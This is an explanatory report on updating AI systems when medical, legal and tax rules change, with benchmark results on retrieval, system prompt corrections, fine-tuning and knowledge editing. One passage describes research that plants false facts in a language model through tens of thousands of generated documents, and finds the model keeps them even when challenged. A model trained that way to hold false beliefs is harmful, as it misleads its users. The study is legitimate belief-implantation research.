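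Each model first answered questions without any document. Each question it answered correctly was then repeated with a short statement of the old recommendation and its year. With no instruction to follow the document, Llama-3.1-8B got 30% of these repeated medical questions wrong and Qwen2.5-7B got 37% wrong. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the error rates rose to 66% and 75%.

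Larger models did not reliably keep their correct answers when given an outdated document. When the prompt included that instruction and called the old document the most current one, Llama-3.1-70B abandoned 91% of its correct medical answers, 35% of its correct legal answers and 17% of its correct answers about software. GPT-5.5, which could state most of the current recommendations, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

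Operators can tell a model to prefer retrieved text over its own knowledge, to stop it from using old rules in its weights. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current recommendation with this instruction, each of the six open models they tested gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions. But the same instruction makes an outdated document more harmful, so it is safe only if the document store reliably excludes outdated documents.

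Real guideline passages are longer and less direct than these one-sentence documents, so both sets of figures may be higher than an operator would see. In Guan and colleagues' test with real search tools, GPT-5 still answered about 15% of questions on newer guidelines wrongly with its better tool. Even when a model has the right text, it may use only part of it.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates would help. For 50 of the reversals, they showed four models the old document and asked the question twice, once as of a date before the rule changed and once as of a date after. A perfect model would always give the old answer for the earlier date and never for the later one, a difference of 100 percentage points. The table gives the actual differences.

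| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Results with dates alone were poor because a document's date doesn't show whether a newer version has replaced it. A document from 2015 may still be valid in 2026, so the model has to rely on what it learned about any revision in training. When the prompt states when the document stopped applying, the model only has to compare two dates, which the larger models did almost perfectly.

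Ordinary software can make that comparison without errors, so an operator should generally use it to filter passages before the model sees them. Labeling each passage with its validity interval, such as "applies to tax years 2018 through 2024", is still worthwhile as a second safeguard, and it is necessary when a question compares two versions and the model has to see both.

Asking the model whether a document looks outdated is unreliable. In one test, Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Models also sometimes followed documents they had labelled outdated or uncertain.

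### Old documents and overlapping versions

Outdated documents can reach the model if they are stored without a validity interval, as may happen with review articles, old training slides or web pages that nobody has entered in a change record. The filter can't compare a missing date, so the operator has to decide how to handle these documents. It is safer to exclude them from searches for rules until someone has dated them.

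Deleting every old version would prevent some of these errors but cause others. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* reports a finding by Cymbler and colleagues that a store with only current law returns the wrong version for questions about the past. It also mentions version-aware retrieval that Nam and colleagues built for amended regulations. A hospital that uses its system only for today's treatment decisions could remove old guidelines from the main search and keep them in an archive for reviewing past cases.

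Another option is to rank newer documents higher without excluding older ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on sets of one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, combining relevance with recency reduced how often models abandoned correct answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking. Ranking newer text higher would also favour the wrong cap for the 2024 tax return.

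A search can also return several versions of one rule because their validity intervals overlap, as the two tax caps would if nobody corrected the old end date. Software can check for overlaps whenever someone adds a version, since two versions of the same rule from the same issuer and place should not normally be in force on the same day. Where the law keeps two versions in force for different groups, the entries need a field recording whom each version covers. The same check can find gaps in which no version appears to apply.

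### Working out the governing date

Even a perfect store will return the wrong rule if the system filters by the wrong date. Each question from Prior and colleagues gave the full date of the events, which made finding the right date easier than it would be in practice. A tenant might write that the landlord gave notice "just before Christmas" or mention no date.

Questions with several dates are also difficult. Suppose a German tenant receives notice on 20 December 2024 and objects by email on 5 January 2025. The date of the objection decides which version applies, so the email is valid. A system that used the first date in the message would apply the old rule and wrongly tell the tenant that the email is invalid.

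The system could first search without a date filter to identify the rule, then check the rule's change record for which date decides the version. It could then find that date in the question and use it to filter the versions. If the date is missing and the versions would give different answers, the system should ask for it. For a question about treating a patient now, today's date is usually a reasonable default.

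A vague date can match more than one version of a rule. Fan and colleagues use a language model to extract dates from a question, then keep every version whose validity interval overlaps with that period. A question that says only "2017" would match both versions of the German rule on blood samples. Asking for the month would usually identify the right version, but for August 2017 the system would still need the exact day.

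Fan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a search agent to take dates into account. A search agent is a model that chooses what to search for and when to stop. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The agent, LegalSearch-R1, builds on the small model Qwen2.5-7B and can search the web, read pages and query the dated store of Chinese statutes. It was trained on 3,584 legal questions, more than half of which mentioned a year. The reward depended on the answer and its format, with no bonus for using a date.

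The agent nevertheless learned to put dates into its searches. On the main test, 502 of its searches mentioned a time, compared with 97 to 227 for other agents trained from the same base model on the same legal questions. In one inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, it found through a web search that the 2021 Civil Code had changed the rules on notarised wills. It then retrieved the earlier Inheritance Law, under which an audio-recorded will could not override a notarised one. The other systems applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite result.

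LegalSearch-R1 averaged 55.9 across seven legal tasks, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which averaged 50.6 without search tools. Nearly all of that lead comes from one task, reciting an article of law as it stood in a given year. LegalSearch-R1 could copy the text from its dated store and scored 96.7, while DeepSeek scored 63.3. Without that task, the averages are 49.1 and 48.4. The store therefore probably explains more of the improvement than the training does. Training the agent without the store also lowered its final reward from 0.561 to 0.469.

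Training like this is most useful when people describe events in their own words and the agent has to plan several searches. If users know the relevant date, an operator could get much of the same benefit by requiring it on the question form.

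## Putting the new rule in the system prompt

Retrieval supplies a rule only if the search finds the right passage. An operator can avoid the risk of a failed search by writing the rule into the system prompt. Anthropic uses the system prompt this way in its Claude apps, to give the model "up-to-date information", according to its *System prompts*.

Updating the system prompt requires no training and takes effect at the next conversation. If the new text is wrong, the operator can restore the old text just as quickly. The update doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned about the old rule, and the old answer may return if someone deletes the new text.

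A new rule in a system prompt only reaches conversations that use that prompt. Anthropic notes that its prompt updates don't apply to its API, the interface through which other organisations build products on its models. A hospital that uses a Claude model through the API therefore has to write its own corrections and repeat them in every product that has a separate prompt. Conversations that are already open may also keep the old prompt, depending on how the operator built the system.

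### A bad and a good update to the same rule

A tenant advice system, for example, needs the German rule that has let tenants object to a notice of termination by email, without a handwritten signature, since 1 January 2025. Its operator might add this line to the end of the prompt:

> Update: tenants can now object by email. Always use the latest law.

The line gives no date, so the model may tell a tenant that an email from December 2024 was a valid objection, and the instruction to use the latest law makes that mistake more likely. The line also doesn't name the country or the kind of objection, so the model may extend the rule to other documents, such as the notice of termination itself. Nor does it mention the handwritten signature. A model that learned the old rule could combine it with the new one and advise the tenant to send an email followed by a signed letter.

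A better update takes its details from the approved change record:

> Under section 574b(1) of the German Civil Code, a residential tenant may object to a landlord's notice of termination in text form, such as an email, if the objection is declared on or after 1 January 2025. These objections no longer need a handwritten signature, but those declared earlier still do. If the date of the objection is unclear, ask for it. This rule does not cover the notice of termination itself.

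The operator should also keep the record's reference number and the date of the last check next to this text, so the next editor can find the source.

No study has directly compared these two kinds of wording, but the larger models in Ahmed and colleagues' test did far better once the prompt stated when a document had stopped applying.

The new text should replace any older instruction on the same point. If the prompt still contains "the tenant must sign by hand", the model has two conflicting rules. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that conflicts between instructions became more common as instructions were added, which partly explained why models followed fewer of them.

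Adding each revision below the last one is also risky. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of changing values and had to give the latest value for each item. Every model became less accurate as the number of superseded values grew. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. Few system prompts contain that many revisions, but an operator can avoid the problem by limiting the prompt to rules that still govern cases and keeping the history in the change records.

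### Whether models use all of a revision

A clear update still fails if the model uses only part of it. Zeng and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with a benchmark, ChronoEvo, built from the 1,709 guideline revisions they had extracted. ChronoEvo provides the most direct evidence on this point because it shows the model the old and new guidance together.

The benchmark has three conditions, which differ in what the model receives:

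- **Full evidence:** the clinical topic, the old recommendation with its year, and supporting passages from the new guideline with its year. The prompt asks the model to update the old recommendation.
- **Prior only:** the topic and the old recommendation, with a request for current guidance.
- **Closed book:** the topic alone, with the same request.

The main results come from the full-evidence condition. Zeng and colleagues do not give separate scores for the other two conditions in the main text, so readers can't tell how much better the model did with the new passages than from memory.

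GPT-5 judged, yes or no, whether each answer reflected the direction of the change, whether it was clinically consistent with the new recommendation, and whether it carried over every clinically important part of it. An answer that meets the last standard achieves full incorporation.

The WHO, for example, lowered its hepatitis B treatment threshold to 2,000 units of viral DNA for patients with raised liver enzymes. An answer that doctors should now "treat at lower viral loads" reflects the revision but gives no threshold. If an answer gives 2,000 but omits the liver enzymes, a doctor who followed it could treat patients who don't qualify under that rule.

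The table shows the results for all 14 models.

| Model | Recognised the revision (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Full incorporation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1 | 91.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3 | 82.4 | 62.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
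| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 78.0 | 58.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9 | 81.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, left something out or got something wrong in more than a fifth of its answers, even with the new evidence in its prompt. Larger models did somewhat better overall, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation stayed almost the same. Going from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B raised full incorporation by 4.7 points but narrowed the gap by only 1.5 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant. Google's medical models had gaps of about 34 and 35 points, slightly more than Qwen3-4B's 32.

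The design of the test may explain part of the gap. The prompt asked for a direct and concise answer, which encourages a model to leave out details. Zeng and colleagues also found that the odds of full incorporation fell by about half for each increase of one standard deviation in the length of the new recommendation. The models saw only selected passages, so if a passage lacked a dose that the reference answer contained, no model could have supplied it from the prompt.

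These models also had to work out the new recommendation from guideline passages. An operator can write the finished rule into the prompt, which should make the task easier, although ChronoEvo did not test this. But each benchmark prompt held one revision and explicitly asked for an update, which made the task easier than it would be in a deployed system.

### Results by type of revision

Zeng and colleagues broke the results down by type of revision for Qwen3-4B only. The model fully incorporated revisions least often when one recommendation replaced another (41.1%) and most often when the guideline removed a recommendation (72.0%). It recognised that the advice had changed in 94.5% of replacements, but often got part of the new advice wrong. Removals were probably easier because they leave fewer details to carry over.

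The other types fell between these two. The variation across all twelve was not statistically significant, and the only pairwise difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons was between replacements and removals.

The types differed more clearly in how often answers kept outdated content:

| Type of revision | Revisions | Answers that kept outdated content (%) |
|---|---|---|
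| Changed strength or certainty of advice | 149 | 10.7 |
| Wider patient group | 104 | 10.6 |
| Narrower patient group | 65 | 9.2 |
| New recommendation | 541 | 3.0 |

The percentages in the first three rows represent only 16, 11 and 6 answers. Still, answers about these three types of change, and about procedural changes, kept outdated content significantly more often than answers about new recommendations, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as text length and the years between editions. One likely reason is that these revisions leave most of the old recommendation in place. For example, when the EAU upgraded its advice on nivolumab, the drug and its use after surgery stayed the same, so a model could easily repeat the old rating along with them.

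Across all types, Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, while 41.5% were incomplete, so at most one in seven incomplete answers repeated the old rule. The rest had other faults, such as a missing condition, the wrong patient group or the wrong strength of advice. An operator who writes a prompt update should therefore state every condition explicitly, and shouldn't treat the absence of the old drug or dose as proof that the model has applied the revision.

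### How serious the omissions were

An orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon checked 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades. They found that 277 recognised the revision (92.3%), 156 fully incorporated it (52.0%) and 238 were clinically correct (79.3%).

Of the 144 answers that did not fully incorporate the revision, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were still consistent with the new guidance. Only one answer that fully incorporated the revision was wrong.

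The sample included 50 answers chosen to add more revisions of certain types, such as replacements, so these percentages do not describe the whole benchmark. Two surgeons also can't represent every specialty the guidelines cover.

The check is most useful as a test of the automatic grading. GPT-5 agreed with the physicians on full incorporation in 85.3% of cases but passed slightly more answers than they did (57.3%), so the real rate of full incorporation may be a little lower than the main table shows.

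GPT-5 extracted the benchmark's revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so an error it tends to make could have affected all three stages. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was almost the same, 31.4 points instead of 32.3. But both graders come from the same company, and nobody has checked all 1,709 revisions by hand.

### Telling the model to put new evidence first

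One possible remedy is to tell the model that new guidance takes priority. Zeng and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-4B stronger instructions without changing the clinical information.

| Outcome | Standard prompt (%) | With the priority instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the revision | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Clinically correct | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Full incorporation | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Kept outdated content | 5.9 | 4.3 |
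| Mixed incompatible old and new advice | 4.5 | 2.7 |

The instruction reduced the number of answers with outdated content by about a quarter (roughly 27 fewer among the 1,709 answers) and slightly increased the share that were clinically correct. The change in the share that fully incorporated the new rule was too small to distinguish from chance. That fits the earlier finding that most incomplete answers did not repeat the old rule. A model that already uses the new advice may still omit whom it covers.

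Adding such an instruction takes an operator almost no effort and probably helps a little. As with retrieved documents, it is safe only if its guidance is current. The test covered only one small model, and a larger one might respond differently.

### How many rules a prompt can hold

The approach also becomes less reliable as rules accumulate. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays while obeying between 10 and 160 rules at once. Software could check every rule, such as required and forbidden words, the opening word and the number of paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of essays that obeyed every rule.

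| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model produced a perfect essay. This result comes from a preprint that has not gone through peer review, but other studies have also found that compliance falls as the number of instructions grows.

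The zeros look worse than they are, because one broken rule is enough to fail an essay. Suppose that a model follows each rule independently with probability *p*. The chance that it follows all *n* rules is

*p*ⁿ

Claude Sonnet 5's result of 23.8% with 40 rules then corresponds to a *p* of about 0.965, so the model may have followed more than 96% of individual rules. Every rule also applied to every essay, whereas a system prompt with 80 tax rules might contain only two that matter for a given question. The operator needs to know how often the model follows those two when the other 78 are present.

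Kutomanov's own experiment, from October 2026, comes closer to measuring that. GPT-4o mini had to replace certain words in a meaningless text, with one rule for each word, so each rule applied only where its word appeared. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle more.

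Expert rules are also harder to apply than word swaps because they have conditions and exceptions. Kutomanov reviews AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark of long instructions from real applications, including conditional ones. The best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions. An operator therefore can't use any of these studies to determine how many rules are safe to include. The practical alternative is to rerun the tests for the existing rules each time someone adds a new one.

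Long conversations also weaken compliance. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that Kutomanov also describes, models had to follow users' requests about things like style and format for 50 turns. Compliance with a single request fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last, and by more than 38% when there were several requests. Replacing a request mid-conversation brought compliance back to its starting level, but it then declined faster. Compliance with a corrected rule could decline in the same way if the rule is added during a conversation.

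Repeating the instructions close to the question can help. In one 2024 experiment in the same review, repeating all requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models fulfilled by 22.3 points on average. Anthropic can similarly append a reminder to the user's message in its apps to help the model follow its instructions in long conversations.

The best position for the rules depends on the model. Eliav found that, with 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Formatting had little consistent effect, except that Gemini Flash did much worse when the rules appeared as prose or in a table.

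A rule in the system prompt also takes up space in unrelated conversations, which adds to the cost. All this favours reserving the prompt for a few important rules and leaving the rest to retrieval.

### What Anthropic puts in its own prompts

Anthropic publishes many of the system prompts for its consumer apps, which show how one developer uses them to handle outdated knowledge. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 24 July, gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. Anthropic instructs the model to point out when later events could have changed an answer and to direct the user to web search. *System Prompts*, Anthropic's archive of earlier versions, gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

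A stated cutoff is a useful general warning, but it doesn't show which rules have changed or which earlier revisions the model has missed.

Anthropic writes corrections for particular facts. The July prompt contains a notice about US export controls that led the company to suspend two of its models on 12 June 2026. It includes the date the government lifted the controls, a link to a statement, an explanation that this notice is the model's only source of information about these events, and an instruction to check for newer information when the model can search. An operator could use the same elements for a rule whose status may change again, such as the US childhood vaccine schedule.

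In another correction, Anthropic instructs the model to recommend the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead of NEDA, and includes the reason, which is that NEDA's helpline has closed. The line appeared in the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 and is still there for Claude Opus 5, whose training data runs at least three months later. Anthropic does not explain why it kept the line. The newer model may still need it, or nobody may have tested whether it does.

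Some corrections replace statements that were once true. In April 2026, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 described it as Anthropic's most advanced model. The later version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* lists newer models and places Opus 4.7 in an earlier generation.

Anthropic also added a rule about children's medicines to Claude Opus 5's system prompt without releasing a new model. The July prompt doesn't include the rule, but the 9 November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) does. When someone asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child, the model should find the product's label through web search and report the dose for the child's age and weight. If it can't find the label, it should not give a dose from memory and should refer the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The rule doesn't apply to health professionals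 who ask for help with their work.

This rule contains no doses, so it stays correct when a manufacturer changes a label. An operator could also direct the model to the official source for other figures that change often, such as tax thresholds. The answer then depends on the search, and the user gets no figure when the search fails. For a child's medicine, giving no figure is much safer than giving a dose from the model's memory.

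Outsiders can see just part of this practice. Anthropic publishes only one version of each current prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) welcomes Anthropic's archive of published prompts but notes that it omits those for two other products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

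An operator can also put a rule in the prompt of a second model that checks messages or answers. Traditional classifiers learn a policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy usually requires new examples and more training. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models that instead read the developer's written policy each time they classify a text, so the developer can change the policy by editing it (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

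OpenAI designed these models for safety policies, such as a platform's rules on what users may post. A tenant advice service could try the same method with a policy that rejects any answer telling a tenant that an objection emailed after 1 January 2025 is invalid. The classifier would check each answer before the tenant saw it. When the law changed again, the operator would need to edit both the main prompt and the policy, or the classifier would start rejecting correct answers.

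The flexibility comes with some loss of accuracy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI acknowledges classifiers trained on large datasets still do better on complex tasks. Applying several policies at once is also harder. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* tested whether the models classified each text correctly under every policy supplied, and called this "a challenging task".

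Even a single policy can be complicated. One sample in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that read policies from the prompt, has 32 rules. Eight decide the case, six are exceptions, ten apply only under certain conditions and eight are distractors. A clinical guideline or tax provision can have a similar structure.

A classifier can also reach the right verdict without using the policy, as the models in Sadhu and colleagues' test often did. Before relying on one, an operator should have it judge the same answers under the old and new policies and confirm that its verdicts change where the rule did.

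## Retraining and editing the model

Correcting a rule in the system prompt or the document store leaves the old version in the model's weights. Changing the weights could fix this and free the space the new rule takes up in the prompt. But in most published tests, models learned new rules only partly, and some methods damaged other knowledge.

### What each method changes

Continued pretraining continues the model's original next-word training on new documents. The operator doesn't have to write questions, but a single guideline rarely provides enough text. *MedGUIDE* (2025) reports a small attempt with 55 decision trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which publishes US cancer guidelines. Most models improved only marginally on questions about the trees, though Meditron-7B nearly doubled its low initial score.

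An operator can have another model write more training text about the new rule. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treated one new fact as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each generated document. Without these precautions, the model tended to mention the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

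Fine-tuning on questions needs less text. The operator writes a few dozen to several thousand questions about the new rule, each with the desired answer, and trains the model to give those answers. In a variant called preference training, the operator provides both the old and new answers to each question and trains the model to favor the new one.

Many operators use LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Apart from a scaling factor, each adjusted table of weights is

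*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *W* is the original table and *B* and *A* are two much narrower ones. With the settings that Huang and colleagues used, an original table of 2,560 by 2,560 has about 6.6 million numbers, but *B* and *A* together have only about 655,000. The operator can store this addition separately and remove it later.

Knowledge editing is meant to change a single fact. The operator supplies a short statement with a subject, an old value and a new value, and the method calculates a change to a few layers of the model that should produce the new value. One such method, AlphaEdit, restricts the change, which should minimize its effect on other stored knowledge. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and attach a small memory instead.

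Expert rules often don't fit this short format. The German rule on tenants' objections includes a date, a type of document and a formal requirement, so an operator would have to split it into several edits and hope the model combined them correctly.

### Why the old rule can survive

None of these methods reliably deletes the old rule. A model may have learned it from thousands of articles, exam questions and patient cases. Training the model to give a new answer to "What is the age threshold?" makes that answer more likely for this question and similar ones, but the model may still apply the old threshold to a patient case with different wording.

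Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found this problem in *FineTuneBench*, an early test of OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services. They collected 125 real changes in medical guidance and wrote a direct question and a short patient case for each. For each model, they picked 50 changes that it did not already follow, trained it on the direct questions, and tested it on both the questions and the patient cases.

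| Model | Direct questions used in training (%) | Patient cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16 | 16 |

One of the changes raised the age for routinely vaccinating adults with no other conditions against RSV, a respiratory virus, from 60 to 75. After training, GPT-4o correctly answered "75 years" when asked directly for the age. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine on the grounds that adults aged 60 and over should have it. An operator who tested only the direct question would have thought the update had worked.

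The same study shows that training can attach a new fact to the wrong date. The OpenAI models learned the temperature at a baseball game on 8 September 2024. When Wu and colleagues changed the year in the question to 2030, a model gave the same temperature instead of responding that the temperature was unknown. The three OpenAI models responded correctly to only 4% to 10% of 50 news questions with future dates. A model that learned a new tax rate this way might also apply it to earlier years.

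These results are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the services may have improved. Wu and colleagues also left most training settings at their defaults. But the gap between reciting a new rule and applying it also appears in later studies.

### Four ways to teach the same revision

The way an operator writes the training questions may affect how well the model applies the rule. Huang and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They prepared the training material in three steps:

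1. They took recommendations from the 2026 NCCN guidelines and asked the model whether each was correct.
2. When the model rejected one, they recorded the answer it preferred and had it explain the clinical difference between the two.
3. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn the current recommendation, the model's own answer and the explanation into questions about patients.

Clinicians reviewed a tenth of the questions after each round and passed 94.8% of those in the final check. The researchers wrote the questions in four formats:

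- **Short answer:** the model reads one case, recommends a treatment or test, and explains why the older answer is wrong.
- **Multiple select:** the model reads one case and chooses all the correct options from a list that mixes old and new practice.
- **Fill in the blank:** the model supplies a missing drug, threshold or decision in one case.
- **Extended matching:** the model reads two or more related cases and matches each to an answer from a shared list.

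Each of the four formats had 2,530 training questions drawn from the same pool of cases, and the researchers used the same LoRA settings for all of them. They tested the models on SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cases they built from a US cancer registry. In each case, the model had to work out a missing part of the patient's cancer stage. They also used HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to real requests from clinicians, to check whether the training had harmed the models' broader clinical ability.

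| Method | Correct stage (%) | Correct stage and reasoning (%) | Broader clinical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6 | 50.7 | 0.247 |
| Extended matching | 64.8 | 59.6 | 0.263 |
| Short answer | 62.7 | 52.1 | 0.253 |
| Multiple select | 61.7 | 55.1 | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5 | 50.9 | 0.237 |
| Plain retrieval | 59.6 | 47.2 | 0.177 |
| CARE (retrieval with extra training) | 60.0 | 52.0 | 0.195 |
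| RECIPE (editing) | 63.8 | 49.2 | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 57.9 | 48.0 | 0.087 |

Extended matching did best on all three measures. It beat short answers by only 2.1 points on staging, but by 7.5 points when the reasoning also had to be correct. In one kidney cancer case, the tumour measured 9 cm and had grown into the main vein of the kidney, which makes it stage III. The model trained on fill-in-the-blank questions relied on the size and answered stage II, while the other three trained models took the vein into account.

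One reason for the difference may be that seeing related cases together, some changed by a revision and some not, helps a model avoid applying the revision too broadly. Huang and colleagues describe a liver cancer guideline that redefined who is at high risk but kept the same follow-up for patients with normal scans and blood tests, so a model should keep its old answer for those patients. In lung cancer, by contrast, a new guideline added the drug zongertinib as a first treatment for tumours with a particular mutation, so the answer should change.

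The researchers tested whether extended matching questions helped simply because they contained 2.72 cases on average, which meant the model saw each case more often. When the researchers gave the other formats as many cases, which took about 2.7 times as much training text, the best of them reached 63.4% on staging. Grouping unrelated cases in the matching questions lowered the score to 62.5%, so the benefit seems to depend partly on putting similar cases side by side.

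### What the editing and retrieval results mean

Both editing methods cut the broader clinical score by more than half. RECIPE improved staging almost as much as extended matching did, but the model gave a correct stage with correct reasoning less often than before. AlphaEdit barely changed staging. An operator who tested only the edited topic might have approved RECIPE without noticing the drop in the broader score.

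Retrieval also did poorly here, although it clearly improved answers in the clinical studies. Plain retrieval added the three best-matching passages to each question, and the model was instructed to answer from them. Many of the clinicians' requests in the broader test probably had little to do with those passages, so the passages may have distracted the small model. A system that searched only when a question needed it might avoid much of this loss.

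GPT-5.4, a larger model, scored 65.1% on staging without any update, about the same as the best trained version of Qwen3-4B. On the broader test it scored 0.538, about twice as high as that version. The training could help a hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers, but a hospital that already uses a much stronger model would gain little by switching to the small one.

### How far to trust the SEER-Bench study

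The study does not directly show that training replaces superseded rules. The "old" answers came from the base model, and Huang and colleagues did not require them to match any past guideline, so some may be errors that no guideline ever contained. The test also counts correct stages but not how many wrong answers follow an earlier rule.

The registry data cover patients diagnosed no later than 2023, before changes such as the 2025 lung cancer staging rules. Physicians checked the cases against current guidance, but that check may have removed some of the cases an operator most needs to test, those in which a revision changed the stage.

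All the researchers work for Xunfei Healthcare Technology, a company that develops medical AI. They published their benchmark and code, so others can check the results. The main comparison uses a 4-billion-parameter model. Extended matching also did best on Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but the study did not train any of the much larger models that many operators use.

The paper also reports results for the same nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B, and all 18 staging and reasoning scores are exactly 0.4 points higher than those for Qwen3-4B. Training two different models would almost never produce such a uniform difference. It could be a mistake in preparing the table, but it needs an explanation before anyone relies on the Llama results, which can't count as independent confirmation. Another group should repeat the main experiment.

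### Whether an edit reaches related questions

A revised rule often affects answers that don't mention it. If a treatment threshold falls, more patients qualify, clinics need more of the drug, and a reminder system has to flag different test results. Researchers call these consequences the ripple effects of an edit.

Knowledge editing has done poorly on questions whose answers follow logically from an edited fact. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. On these questions, AlphaEdit scored 21%, the older method MEMIT 19%, and SUIT, the paper's new method, 26%. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes such questions as the most difficult part of the problem.

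Edits to medical knowledge show a similar weakness. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected medical exam questions that a model answered wrongly and edited the right answers into it one at a time. They then tested the model on the same question, a new patient scenario that needed the same knowledge, and an unrelated question it had previously answered correctly. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

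| Method | Edited question (%) | New scenario (%) | Unrelated question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 |

The original exam questions have four options, so MEMIT's results are close to chance. The first row shows 0% and 100% because the researchers chose the questions that way. Some of the earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses that any small change could upset, so the last column may overstate the damage.

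Using the method with explanations instead of just answers improved the results by 6% to 11% on average, depending on the model. The exam questions tested gaps in a model's knowledge rather than revisions to rules, but when a rule changes, an operator could try the same approach by including the reason in the training material.

Training on many varied documents carried over much better in a study by Slocum and colleagues. They taught 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without asking about it, such as writing code for a smart oven. The model usually applied the new fact, unless the fact contradicted basic science. A system prompt written to be as convincing as possible also worked on these tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

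The researchers challenged the new fact by telling the model to reason from first principles and, in another test, by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The model given the fact in its system prompt often abandoned it, while the model trained on documents usually kept it. These tests may understate how well system prompts work for real revisions, because the facts were false and the model was partly right to abandon them. Training on documents also required tens of thousands of documents for one fact, and the study did not test clinical guidelines or laws.

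### Making one update after another

An operator has to update rules repeatedly, and each change to the weights can disturb earlier changes. In Chen and colleagues' study, accuracy on the edited questions fell close to zero after 50 to 100 successive LoRA updates. Accuracy also fell quickly with MEMIT, which damaged the models' general abilities. After 50 MEMIT edits, both Llama models scored zero on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and their output included strings of random punctuation.

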